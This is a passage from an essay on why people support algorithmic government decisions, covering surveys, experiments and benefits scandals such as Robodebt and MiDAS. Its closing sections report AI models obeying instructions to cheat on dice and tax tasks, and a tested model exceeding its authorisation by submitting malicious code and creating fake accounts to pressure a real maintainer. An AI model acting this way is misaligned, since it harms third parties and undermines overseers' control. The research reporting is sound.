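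Participants rated six uses of AI, which König grouped into administration, assisting political decisions and replacing politicians. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint of the scale. König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted. For administration and advice, the answers hardly mattered, and general optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support. For replacing politicians, optimism mattered less than half as much, and ideas of democracy became important:

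| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and decisions that citizens can keep challenging | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the people's one true will | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best solution | No clear difference |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians left to get on with the job | Higher |
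| Majoritarian-relativist | Whatever most people want at the time | Higher |

People who were happy to leave politicians alone were more willing to replace them with AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI appeals to people who are angry with politicians. The result for populists is weaker evidence than it looks, because König deliberately left hostility to elites out of the measure of populism.

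König measured discontent separately by asking about satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politicians and trust in institutions. None of these was linked to support for AI in administration or as an adviser. People less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to see AI replace politicians, and lower trust in institutions showed a similar link when König tested it alone. König concluded that discontent does not explain support for AI, and suggested that unhappy citizens might want other remedies, such as more chances to take part. Pickering and colleagues' results from the UK and Japan support the same conclusion about discontent.

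In 2026, Americans' low opinion of policymakers was not enough to make them enthusiastic about AI. AP-NORC (2026), working with the civic organisation USAFacts, surveyed 1,036 adults and found that just 10% thought policymakers' decisions were always or often based on facts. Yet 52% expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and only 14% expected more good than harm.

In the same poll, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. If support for algorithms depends on who is in charge, Democrats should have become more supportive of using them in federal agencies over those two years, and Republicans less. A pollster could have checked this by asking the same question before and after the change of president. But Democrats might also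 distrust any algorithm that a Republican administration had chosen, which would hide the effect.

General discontent with politicians seems to affect support for machines differently than dislike of a particular official does. Someone who is tired of politicians can hope for better ones, but respondents in the Federal Reserve experiment were thinking of a specific person the AI would replace.

### Why fear of a biased official can support both views

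Much of this evidence also fits the view that people trust machines because machines lack self-interest. A woman's fear that a man will underrate her explains why she wants another evaluator, and her belief that machines don't take sides explains why an algorithm looks like a good one. Castelo's finding that people in more corrupt settings lean towards algorithms also fits both views.

Pethig and Kroenung's own explanation combines the two. They argue that women choose the algorithm when they see it as more objective than the particular human they would otherwise face, a comparison they call "relative algorithmic objectivity". This could also explain what Cornil and colleagues found. A liberal who thinks conservative officials are biased may call an AI more impartial because they are comparing it with those officials, rather than bending their beliefs to suit their politics.

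The result for academics and consultants supports this reply. If people only wanted to disrupt a policy they disliked, an outside consultant might do as well as a computer. The pattern appeared only for AI, which suggests that people believe something particular about machines, perhaps that a machine owes nothing to either party. But people may have firmer opinions about the politics of academics than of AI, which would leave less room for wishful thinking about academics.

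Fear can't explain everyone who prefers a machine. In the experiment by Claudy and colleagues, some people chose the machine over a human biased in their favour, even though they had nothing to fear from that human and something to lose by the choice.

The experiments on race show roughly how much support for machines depends on the official. In Miller and Keiser's study, 59% of Black respondents preferred the camera to White officers, and 43% preferred it to Black officers. The officers' race therefore accounts for about a quarter of the camera's support among those who saw White officers. The rest could come from trust in cameras or from distrust of police of any race.

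## Does the belief cause the support?

The belief that machines want nothing and do as they're told can explain public support only if people hold it and it changes what they will accept. Many studies that link this belief to support measured both in the same people at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first or whether something else caused both.

### Do people think machines do as they are told?

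A large minority of Americans do. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults about generative AI, which produces text, images or music.

| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| are designed to operate with the public's best interest | 28.9% | 29.5% | 41.6% |
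| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22.3% | 25.0% | 52.8% |
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

More people accepted than rejected the idea that AI only follows orders, but just 7.4% agreed strongly. At least one in eight respondents must think that AI does what people tell it without agreeing that its designers intend to serve the public's interest. Nearly two thirds wanted to hold the systems themselves responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only follows instructions, though they may have had the companies in mind.

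The survey's introduction may have lowered the figure for obedience. Eom and colleagues first told respondents that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision".

Respondents were also probably not thinking of tax or welfare software. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that when 5,119 American adults named the first technology that AI brought to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Government systems were not among the answers given by at least 3% of people. Someone could easily believe that a chatbot has a mind of its own but a benefits calculator doesn't.

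Evidence on whether people think AI has goals is thinner. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37% of respondents thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it didn't, and 16% weren't sure. The survey, from September 2025, had only 353 respondents. They may not be typical, because Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* describes what seems to be the same group. A larger survey, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, found that 41% of 1,509 adults were very or extremely concerned about this. People with that worry probably don't believe that AI will always do as it's told, unless they are worried about the people giving the orders.

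People also judge a machine separately from its maker. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in three rounds of its global survey in 2025, with about 1,000 people each, people trusted chatbots but not the companies behind them. In one round, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, though the project's own post puts the chatbot figure at 50%.

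People trusted the chatbot and its maker to different degrees, which suggests they didn't think the chatbot simply served its maker. Many seem to judge the machine by how it treats them. This helps a government that wants people to trust its software, but it also means people may pay too little attention to who wrote its instructions.

People can trust a machine to be fair without wanting it to decide. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that in the same project's surveys, almost 40% thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision about daily life, while about 31% thought a person would. Only 3.7% were willing to let AI make the choice.

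### Machines with interests of their own

People readily treat a machine as having interests when told what those interests are. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people. Psychologists use "warmth" for how trustworthy and friendly someone seems, and "competence" for how capable and confident they seem. The studies tested whether people see an AI as warmer when its interests match their own, as earlier research had found they do with other people.

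In one study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI player. In each round, both players received ten tokens and could give any number of them to the other, and every token given became five. The pair earned the most if both gave all their tokens, but each player could earn more by keeping their own. Participants earned a cent per token. The researchers had trained the AI players with rewards that depended to different degrees on the human's score, and participants read an explanation of this.

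In the first round, participants gave an average warmth rating of 2.26 to AI players whose rewards were least tied to their own, 2.80 to those in the middle, and 3.08 to those whose rewards were most closely tied. Participants who saw their AI player as warmer also gave it more tokens.

These participants trusted a machine more when it "wanted" what they wanted. That is a problem for a simple version of the belief, in which people trust machines because machines can't want anything. But the participants had read about the machine's rewards, and someone who reads only that "a computer will decide" may not think about rewards at all.

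Seeming obedient may also make a machine look less competent. AI players that moved without waiting for a button press came across as more competent than those that waited (3.68 against 3.36). Waiting for a prompt isn't quite the same as following a rule, but people who want a capable decision-maker may not be impressed by one that only does what it's told.

### Choosing who divides the money

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) describes the redistribution experiment mentioned earlier, which tested whether fear of a biased human makes people choose a machine when their own money is at stake. The 192 participants, nearly all students, came from a University of Hamburg research pool. They earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then paired them up and showed them what each had earned. Each person chose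 whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens, and if the two disagreed, one of their choices was selected at random. Everyone made six choices, each with a different partner.

The human was a stranger who was told to decide fairly and was paid a flat 10 euros. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other had none, about 76% of respondents left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability.

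The researchers created a possible source of bias by having everyone pick a favourite from two paintings. Earlier experiments had found that even a trivial shared taste can make people favour their own group. Some participants learned which painting their partner and the human decision-maker preferred, and others didn't.

| What participants knew about the paintings | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
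| Nothing | 63.3% |
| The human shared their taste but not their partner's | 63.4% |
| They and their partner had the same taste | 63.5% |
| The human shared their partner's taste but not theirs | 64.6% |

The threat of bias barely changed the share of participants who chose the algorithm, which remained a majority. Participants had noticed the threat, since those who saw the painting choices later rated the decisions about a third of a point lower on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction.

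However, a taste in paintings gives people little reason to expect discrimination, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. When Claudy and colleagues told people outright that a human was biased against them, the share choosing the machine rose sharply. The Hamburg result therefore shows that a machine can be popular without fear of bias, but not that such fear never matters.

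The human also had nothing to gain, so a wish to avoid self-interested people can't easily explain the 63% either. Participants may have wanted a decision based on hundreds of opinions instead of one. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that people may value an algorithm for treating all cases alike, but they call this speculation.

When the researchers changed the actual risk of bias in the experiment, people's choices stayed the same. In a questionnaire afterward, people who thought it was easy for humans to be unbiased were somewhat more likely to have chosen the human, though this result passed only a lenient statistical test. A researcher who had asked only that question might have concluded that beliefs about bias drive the choice.

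Participants then rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on both fairness and satisfaction when the outcomes were comparable. The algorithm also treated luck, effort and talent separately and sometimes combined them in ways that fit no principle, such as splitting what someone had earned by effort but leaving coin-toss winnings alone. This happened in 13% of its decisions and 3% of the human ones, and participants rated such decisions about 1.4 points less fair, whoever made them. A government could therefore win support for an algorithm in advance and still disappoint people with the algorithm's decisions.

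### An adviser who might betray you

*Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025) examines self-interest itself, in a study of betrayal aversion, a dislike of having one's trust broken that goes beyond the dislike of losing money. An earlier version in Kormylo's dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), gives the details.

In the main experiment, 275 Americans played a 40-round investment game for real money. In each round, they could decide how much to invest or let an adviser decide. For some, the adviser was a business student they met on a video call, and for others it was an algorithm. Both used the same formula, so the advice was identical. After ten rounds, some participants read that the adviser might occasionally make a self-interested decision, and others that it might make an accidental error. Neither warning changed the expected return.

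| Warning | Used the human adviser | Used the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental error | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Self-interested decision | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about self-interest made people less willing to rely on the human adviser, but not on the algorithm. This cost them money, because the human adviser was better at investing than they were. A second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, found a similar pattern.

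This is the best evidence that people care about motives in their own right. Someone who cared only about results should have reacted similarly to both warnings, unless they expected deliberate over-investing to cost more than an accident. But without a warning, the algorithm was no more popular than the human, so its apparent lack of self-interest seems to have helped only once participants had a reason to doubt the human.

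It is unclear what participants thought the warning meant. In each round, they were reminded only that the adviser would occasionally over-invest when the market wasn't clearly good. That suggests greed in a person, but in a program it could look like a flaw in the settings. The difference between human and algorithm was also smaller in the first ten rounds after the warning, and could have been due to chance. When Nyilasy and colleagues told people that an AI had put money before ethics, its reputation did suffer.

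### Doubting a machine and disliking it

Even if people prefer one decision-maker to another, the preference can have different sources. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about ability from plain dislike. In her model, someone judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. The human's advantage is:

*w* × (*μ*H − *μ*A) + (*c*A − *c*H)

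Here *μ*H and *μ*A are the abilities the judge expects of humans and algorithms, and *c*H and *c*A measure how much the judge dislikes using work from each. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the judge relies on expectations instead of the work itself. It decreases as the work's quality becomes clearer.

Suppose a man expects humans to score 70 and algorithms 60, and his dislike of algorithms adds 2 points to the human's advantage. When the work is hard to judge and the weight on his expectations, *w*, is 0.5, that advantage is 0.5 × 10 + 2, or 7 points. When the work is easy to judge and *w* is 0.1, it is 3 points. With perfect information, only the 2 points from dislike remain. A gap that shrinks as quality becomes clearer therefore suggests doubts about ability, and a constant gap suggests dislike.

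Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. They judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned 50 pence for each right judgement. Some judged answers to questions with clear mathematical solutions, and others judged answers to policy questions that left more room for opinion. They were told that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or were told nothing about the source, but the answers were the same regardless of the stated source.

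People did not clearly favour the economists on either kind of question. They may have neither doubted nor disliked algorithms, or their confidence in algorithms may have offset their dislike. If the man in the example expected algorithms to score 4 points higher than humans, his confidence would add 2 points at a *w* of 0.5, exactly offsetting his dislike. There was no sign of this in Antoniou's data, but each main group had fewer than 70 people, so small effects would have been easy to miss.

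Distrust of a corrupt official could enter either part of the formula, as a belief that the official makes worse decisions or as a dislike that remains even when the decisions are right. An experiment could measure the two separately by varying both the official's motives and the evidence of how good the decisions are.

### Why an "indirect effect" can mislead

Several of the studies described earlier, including the one by Nyilasy and colleagues, used mediation analysis to link a belief to people's reactions. In this method, researchers usually estimate how much the description changes the belief, then how much support rises with the belief among people who read the same description. They multiply the two estimates and call the result the indirect effect.

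In a study of 901 people, McKee and colleagues described AI systems whose rewards either did or didn't come from helping people with their goals. Those who read about the helpful rewards rated the system's interests as 0.16 points closer to their own on a five-point scale. Each extra point of shared interest was associated with 0.56 more warmth. Multiplying the two gives the reported indirect effect, 0.09.

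The 0.16 can be read as a causal effect because people were randomly assigned what to read. The 0.56 could reflect other differences between people, since nobody was randomly assigned to believe that a machine shared their interests. For example, someone who likes technology might give high ratings for both shared interests and warmth.

Suppose 400 people read about a city that issues building permits. Half read that a computer decides, and half read that an official does. They rate the decision-maker's impartiality and their own support from 0 to 10. In each group, half the people dislike officials, and this dislike directly affects both ratings. The ratings would then be correlated even if belief in impartiality had no effect on support.

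| Who decides | Respondent's attitude | Perceived impartiality | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Dislikes officials | 8 | 7 |
| Computer | Doesn't mind officials | 6 | 5 |
| Official | Dislikes officials | 4 | 3 |
| Official | Doesn't mind officials | 6 | 5 |

People rate the computer 7 for impartiality on average and the official 5, so reading about the computer instead of the official raises belief in impartiality by 2 points. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of perceived impartiality goes with one extra point of support. The indirect effect through this belief is therefore 2 × 1, or 2 points. Average support is 6 for the computer and 4 for the official, which is also a gap of 2, so belief in impartiality seems to explain the computer's entire advantage.

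Suppose a newspaper convinces everyone that the computer is biased, and its impartiality rating falls by 3 points. The analysis predicts that support will also fall by 3 points. But support doesn't change, because the computer's supporters wanted it to keep officials away from their permits.

Measuring dislike of officials would help, but an ordinary statistical control for it wouldn't solve the problem, because the same dislike raises support for the computer and lowers it for the official. The researchers would have to compare people with the same attitude who had read the same version, and identify everything else that might affect both ratings. Support can also shape the belief, which Cornil and colleagues suspect is happening when people find AI more impartial under policies they oppose.

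Mediation analysis is still useful for finding weak explanations. If a description doesn't change a belief, or the belief is unrelated to support, the belief probably explains little of the description's effect on support.

### An experiment that could separate the three views

To find out what effect a belief has, researchers have to change what the belief is about and keep everything else the same. In a hypothetical experiment, a city gives grants to repair flooded homes and is considering using a computer program instead of an official to decide who gets one. Every respondent learns that independent assessors checked 1,000 past cases and found that the official and the program would each have got 950 right. The same supervisor can overrule either one, and applicants have the same right of appeal. Respondents then move a slider from 0 (the official should decide) to 100 (the program should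 decide).

The researchers randomly vary three facts:

- **Who wrote the program's objective:** the official or the head of the city's audit office.
- **Whether that person gains:** the author gets either a fixed salary or a bonus for keeping spending on grants down. Nobody else gets a bonus.
- **The official's politics:** the official belongs to the respondent's own party or to a rival one. The head of the audit office belongs to neither.

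The three views predict different results:

| Who wrote the objective | Machines want nothing | Results and control | Verdict on the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official, no bonus | Program preferred | No preference | Little preference |
| The official, with a bonus | Program strongly preferred | No preference | Little preference |
| The audit head, no bonus | Program preferred | No preference | Program preferred if the official is a rival, official preferred if an ally |
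| The audit head, with a bonus | Program preferred | No preference | Program preferred if the official is a rival, official preferred if an ally |

If people trust machines because machines want nothing, they should prefer the program in every case. The preference should be strongest when the official has a bonus, because the official then profits from saying no. A bonus for the audit head should matter little, because the program doesn't receive it.

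If people care only about results and control, the slider should average about 50 in every version.

If support for algorithmic government depends on what people think of the officials in charge, the official's party should matter most, but only when someone else wrote the program's objective. A program that follows the official's own instructions leaves the official in control.

A fourth possible result is that people turn against the program when the audit head has a bonus and the official doesn't. That would mean they care about self-interest but look for it in whoever wrote the instructions. This would be sensible, because an official can object to an unfair rule, while an obedient program will apply it to every case.

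If answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point average effect of the bonus. It would need about 4,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how the official's allies and rivals react to the choice of author.

The hardest part would be keeping expected accuracy the same. Someone who hears about the bonus may stop believing that the program gets 950 cases right, which would change the results they expect as well as the motives they see. It would be better to test the wording on separate volunteers first, and revise it until they expect the same accuracy with and without the bonus, than to drop the doubters afterwards. The bonus would create more doubters in some versions than in others, so dropping them would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

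## When a machine follows its instructions and harms people anyway

Computers can harm people even if they are selfless and obedient, the traits that lead some people to want them to make decisions. In several recent benefits scandals, hundreds of thousands of people received bills for money they didn't owe. The software had nothing to gain, and much of the harm came from instructions it carried out correctly.

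If software harms people only because it did not run perfectly, the cause is an error, such as a bug or a mistyped record, and a programmer can fix it without changing the software's purpose. If the harm would have happened anyway, it is a specification failure, meaning the software was given the wrong objective. Better engineering can then increase the harm by making the software more efficient at the wrong task. Officials can add to either kind of harm, for example by fining people automatically or carrying on after a tribunal has ruled against them.

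An obedient, disinterested machine can fail the public in three ways:

- **Its objective is a poor stand-in for what people wanted.** An inspectorate that wants good teaching may rank schools by exam results because it can't measure teaching directly. Schools with well-off pupils will then tend to come out on top.
- **Its objective omits a cost.** A traffic system that minimises average journey times may send lorries past a primary school, because nobody included danger to children in the calculation.
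- **It faithfully serves a principal whose interests differ from the public's.** A minister facing an election could have grant software favour marginal seats, and the software would do so reliably.

The grant software counts as a specification failure only from the public's point of view. The minister got exactly what he wanted, so testing the software against its instructions would find nothing wrong.

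### Catching fraud among a million claimants

Suppose a benefits office has a million claimants, and 1% of them are committing fraud. It buys a system that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. The system flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants. About 85% of the 58,500 people flagged have done nothing wrong.

This happens without any malfunction because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more accusations than a high detection rate among fraudsters. A minister could truthfully call the system 95% accurate because it classifies 95% of all claimants correctly, but a system that never accused anyone would be 99% accurate. Respondents in the British experiment on visas and parking permits couldn't tell from a single accuracy figure who would suffer from the mistakes.

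Telling the system to catch as much fraud as possible makes the problem worse. Systems like this usually give each claimant a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the office accuses people. With a lower threshold, the office catches more fraudsters but also accuses more honest people. The table shows four invented settings, with the original system in the second row. The last two columns score each setting under two objectives.

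| Setting | Fraudsters accused | Honest people accused | Score if only fraud counts | Score if each false accusation costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6,000 | 4,950 | 6,000 | 5,505 |
| Original | 9,000 | 49,500 | 9,000 | 4,050 |
| Loose | 9,500 | 118,800 | 9,500 | −2,380 |
| Accuse everyone | 10,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | −89,000 |

If the objective counts only fraud, accusing honest people doesn't affect the score, so the best setting is to accuse everyone. Even moving from the original setting to the loose one accuses 69,300 more honest people to catch 500 more fraudsters, or about 139 for each extra fraudster.

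The last column subtracts a tenth of a point for each false accusation, so ten of them cancel out one fraudster caught, and the strict setting scores best. If it took 20 to cancel out one catch, the original setting would score best. Someone has to choose the size of this penalty, and leaving it out of the objective amounts to setting it at zero. The choice is a moral judgement about how many innocent people an office may accuse to catch a guilty one.

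A real office would stop well short of accusing everyone, because it has to pay investigators to look into each case. That limit disappears if the computer also sends out the fines. The harm therefore depends a lot on what follows an accusation. An honest person can answer a letter asking for a payslip in an afternoon, but an automatic penalty can leave them unable to pay their rent.

### Robodebt

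From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry written by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but tax records covered a whole year. The averaging calculation divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported each fortnight. A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. She would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed, although she reported everything correctly.

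The arithmetic is right, so the failure is in the specification rather than the code. A yearly average is a poor estimate of fortnightly income, especially for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

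The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

Simple mistakes added to the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes markers on people's files that should have protected vulnerable recipients but often lapsed. It also mentions numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, which did not stop the scheme. According to a summary of the inquiry's report, the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government continued the scheme until November 2019.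 Only officials' choices can explain why the averaging rule was allowed to keep producing false debts for so long.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials' choices mattered even more in the Netherlands. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their "risk of inaccuracy". The scores helped determine which parents a civil servant would check.

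Parents can easily forget a document or get a figure wrong without committing fraud. But from 2012 onwards, the authorities regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in any document incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The model was instructed to look for likely mistakes, and officials treated those mistakes as fraud. A perfect model would therefore have flagged even more parents for officials to punish.

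DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, but some of those families may have had other problems, so the figure doesn't show how many removals the benefits affair caused.

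The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that, on average, the authorities selected parents of foreign descent for checks and similar action up to twice as often as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Software can produce a gap like this without any prejudice, because even a neutral-looking feature, such as a postal code, may be correlated with nationality, as Amnesty International points out. But the authorities also treated dual nationality itself as grounds for suspicion.

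A first parliamentary inquiry established what had happened. A second asked how it could have happened, and its remit covered the government's whole approach to fraud, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. That scope seems right, because replacing the model would have left the harsh rules in place.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

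Michigan's system is the closest of the four to the invented benefits office. From October 2013 to August 2015 (State of Michigan, 2023), its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the agency had automatically imposed large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

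The agency then took people's wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the state attorney general's office (State of Michigan, 2022). One claimant told Michigan Public (2022) that they had to work 12 hours a day of overtime, without sleep, once the state began taking the money. The broadcaster reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

The state also acknowledged that MiDAS had a 93% error rate when humans didn't review its findings, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. MiDAS may have been broken, but a system can be wrong that often while working exactly as designed. The invented system worked as designed and was wrong in 85% of its accusations. It would have been wrong in 93% if only 0.4% of its claimants had been committing fraud, instead of 1%.

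The error rate alone can't show how much of the harm came from bad code or data and how much from the rules MiDAS applied. Either way, officials decided to let its findings take effect without a human check. With that check, many of the false findings would have wasted staff time instead of leading to seized tax refunds.

The state returned the money it had taken but fought for years against paying damages. In January 2024 a court approved a US$20 million settlement that covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused.

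### England's exam grades in 2020

In England the instruction was much easier to defend. When the pandemic stopped the 2020 exams, schools submitted the grades they thought their pupils would have got. Exam boards then adjusted those grades with a statistical model from Ofqual, the exams regulator.

Ofqual, the regulator, wanted to avoid grade inflation, in which more pupils get high grades without having learned more. HEPI's *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, a commentary from a higher education think tank, describes this as a central policy since 2012 and the model as based largely on past results. The education journalist Dickens reported that teachers' A-level grades were around 12 percentage points higher than the previous year's results. Leaving the teachers' grades unchanged would also have been unfair to pupils whose teachers had graded strictly.

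But keeping national results steady does not ensure that each pupil gets the grade they would have earned. Suppose a school has never had an A* in physics, and then an exceptional pupil arrives. A model that relies on the school's history will probably mark her down, and the national totals will still look right. Ofqual anticipated this problem. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes analyses, considered before results day, that looked for such pupils, especially "extremely able students attending centres with more average intakes".

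Carr (2020) reported in *Schools Week* that nearly 40% of A-level grades went down, and that the poorest pupils' grades fell by more than those of better-off pupils. Ofqual replied that it had found no evidence of bias. Its *Annex Q* (2020) reported that the adjustments were similar across social groups. The gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and larger for poorer pupils at lower grades. This makes the charge of class bias less clear-cut than the complaint about unusual pupils, which doesn't depend on the averages.

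Ofqual soon abandoned the calculated grades, and pupils got their teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Ofqual admits in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". The model had mostly done what Ofqual built it to do. People made the disputed choice, to put steady national results ahead of individual pupils, before any computer produced a grade.

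### Diella and the agency behind it

In these four cases, the officials could at least say they were trying to protect public money or exam standards. A machine's obedience to someone with worse intentions is harder to detect, and Albania's supposedly incorruptible AI "minister" shows why.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society, a state body, originally built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* ("Albanian minister created with AI to fight corruption"). A year after Diella's appointment, the agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig public tenders, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, in the Albanian newspaper Gazeta Telegraf, credits the story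 to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists.

These are allegations against people at an agency, and they don't show that Diella ever steered a contract. Even if every allegation were true, Diella could be as disinterested as its creators promised, because that promise covered only the software, not the people who control it.

Sula (2026) goes much further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* ("Albania: the Diella scam, an AI to hide corruption"), calling the avatar a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation of the agency can't prove this by itself, because the government could have commissioned Diella in good faith from an agency with corrupt staff. Prime Minister Rama was still defending the project in September 2026, telling the UN General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services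 more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Accountability requires someone to answer for the decisions. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape them.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Someone who delegates a dishonest task usually needs help, and a human helper may refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether machines make dishonesty easier.

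In one study, 597 people watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so claiming a six always paid best. Some reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported their rolls | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
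| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Hardly anyone lied in person, but about 85% of those with a dial set it to something other than full accuracy. The researchers think that vague instructions make people feel less like they are cheating, because they can get the result without spelling out the lie. In a second experiment with 801 people, those who chose to use the machine behaved in nearly the same way.

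Some government targets work like the dial. A minister who would never write "reject people who qualify" might happily set a target for reducing the cost of claims. The experiment suggests that a broad objective can bring out dishonesty that a detailed rule would discourage, although it didn't test ministers and its participants were playing for a few cents.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. One task used the die again, and the other involved declaring earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to cheat completely, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The machines obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

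People asked for about as much cheating from machines as from humans in the die task, and only slightly more in the tax task, but the machines refused less often. Their obedience and their lack of self-interest both worked against honesty. A person asked to cheat may want to avoid feeling like a cheat or getting a reputation as one, and that self-interest protects other people.

The experiments used older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding a ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced cheating the most, though it usually didn't eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. People don't reliably refuse either. According to The New Daily, the Robodebt inquiry heard evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

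### When the machine goes beyond its instructions

A benefits formula can't do anything except calculate, but AI agents sometimes take steps that nobody authorised.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found that models in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026).

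Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a model told to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. This rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen in everyday use, because UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

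The institute's researchers then recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

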